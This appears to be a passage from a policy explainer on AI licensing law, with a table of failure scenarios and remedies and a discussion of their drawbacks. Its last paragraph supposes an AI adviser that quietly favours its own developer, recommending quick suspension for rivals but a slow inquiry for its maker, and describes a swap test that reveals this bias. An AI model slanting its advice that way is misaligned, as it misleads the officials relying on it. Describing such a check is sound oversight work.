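| Better algorithms make powerful models cheap to train | Dangerous models fall below the computing threshold | Review the threshold every year and test what models can do |
| Progress stalls | Companies bear the cost for little benefit | End the law after five years unless parliament renews it |
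| A licensed model causes a serious accident | The regulator takes months to withdraw the licence | Allow it to suspend a licence within days |

Some of these changes would help in several futures. Independent testers, for example, would be useful whether three companies or thirty build advanced models. Régis and colleagues describe a similar approach in a new guide for policymakers. They recommend reducing society's vulnerabilities, limiting how far harm can spread and keeping the ability to adapt.

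The changes also have drawbacks. An expiry date would protect companies from a pointless law, but it would also give them a date by which to lobby against a useful one. A government that keeps its options open may act too late to prevent permanent damage from an accident.

An AI adviser can help by looking for weaknesses that the ministry has missed. Asking it for weaknesses is safer than asking it for a verdict on licences, because officials can check whether each weakness follows from the scenario. But the adviser may still favour its own developer, so the ministry should run the accident scenario several times, naming a different company each time. If the adviser recommends suspending the licence within days when a rival is responsible but proposes a longer inquiry when its own developer is, the ministry has found a bias it can correct for before it writes the law.
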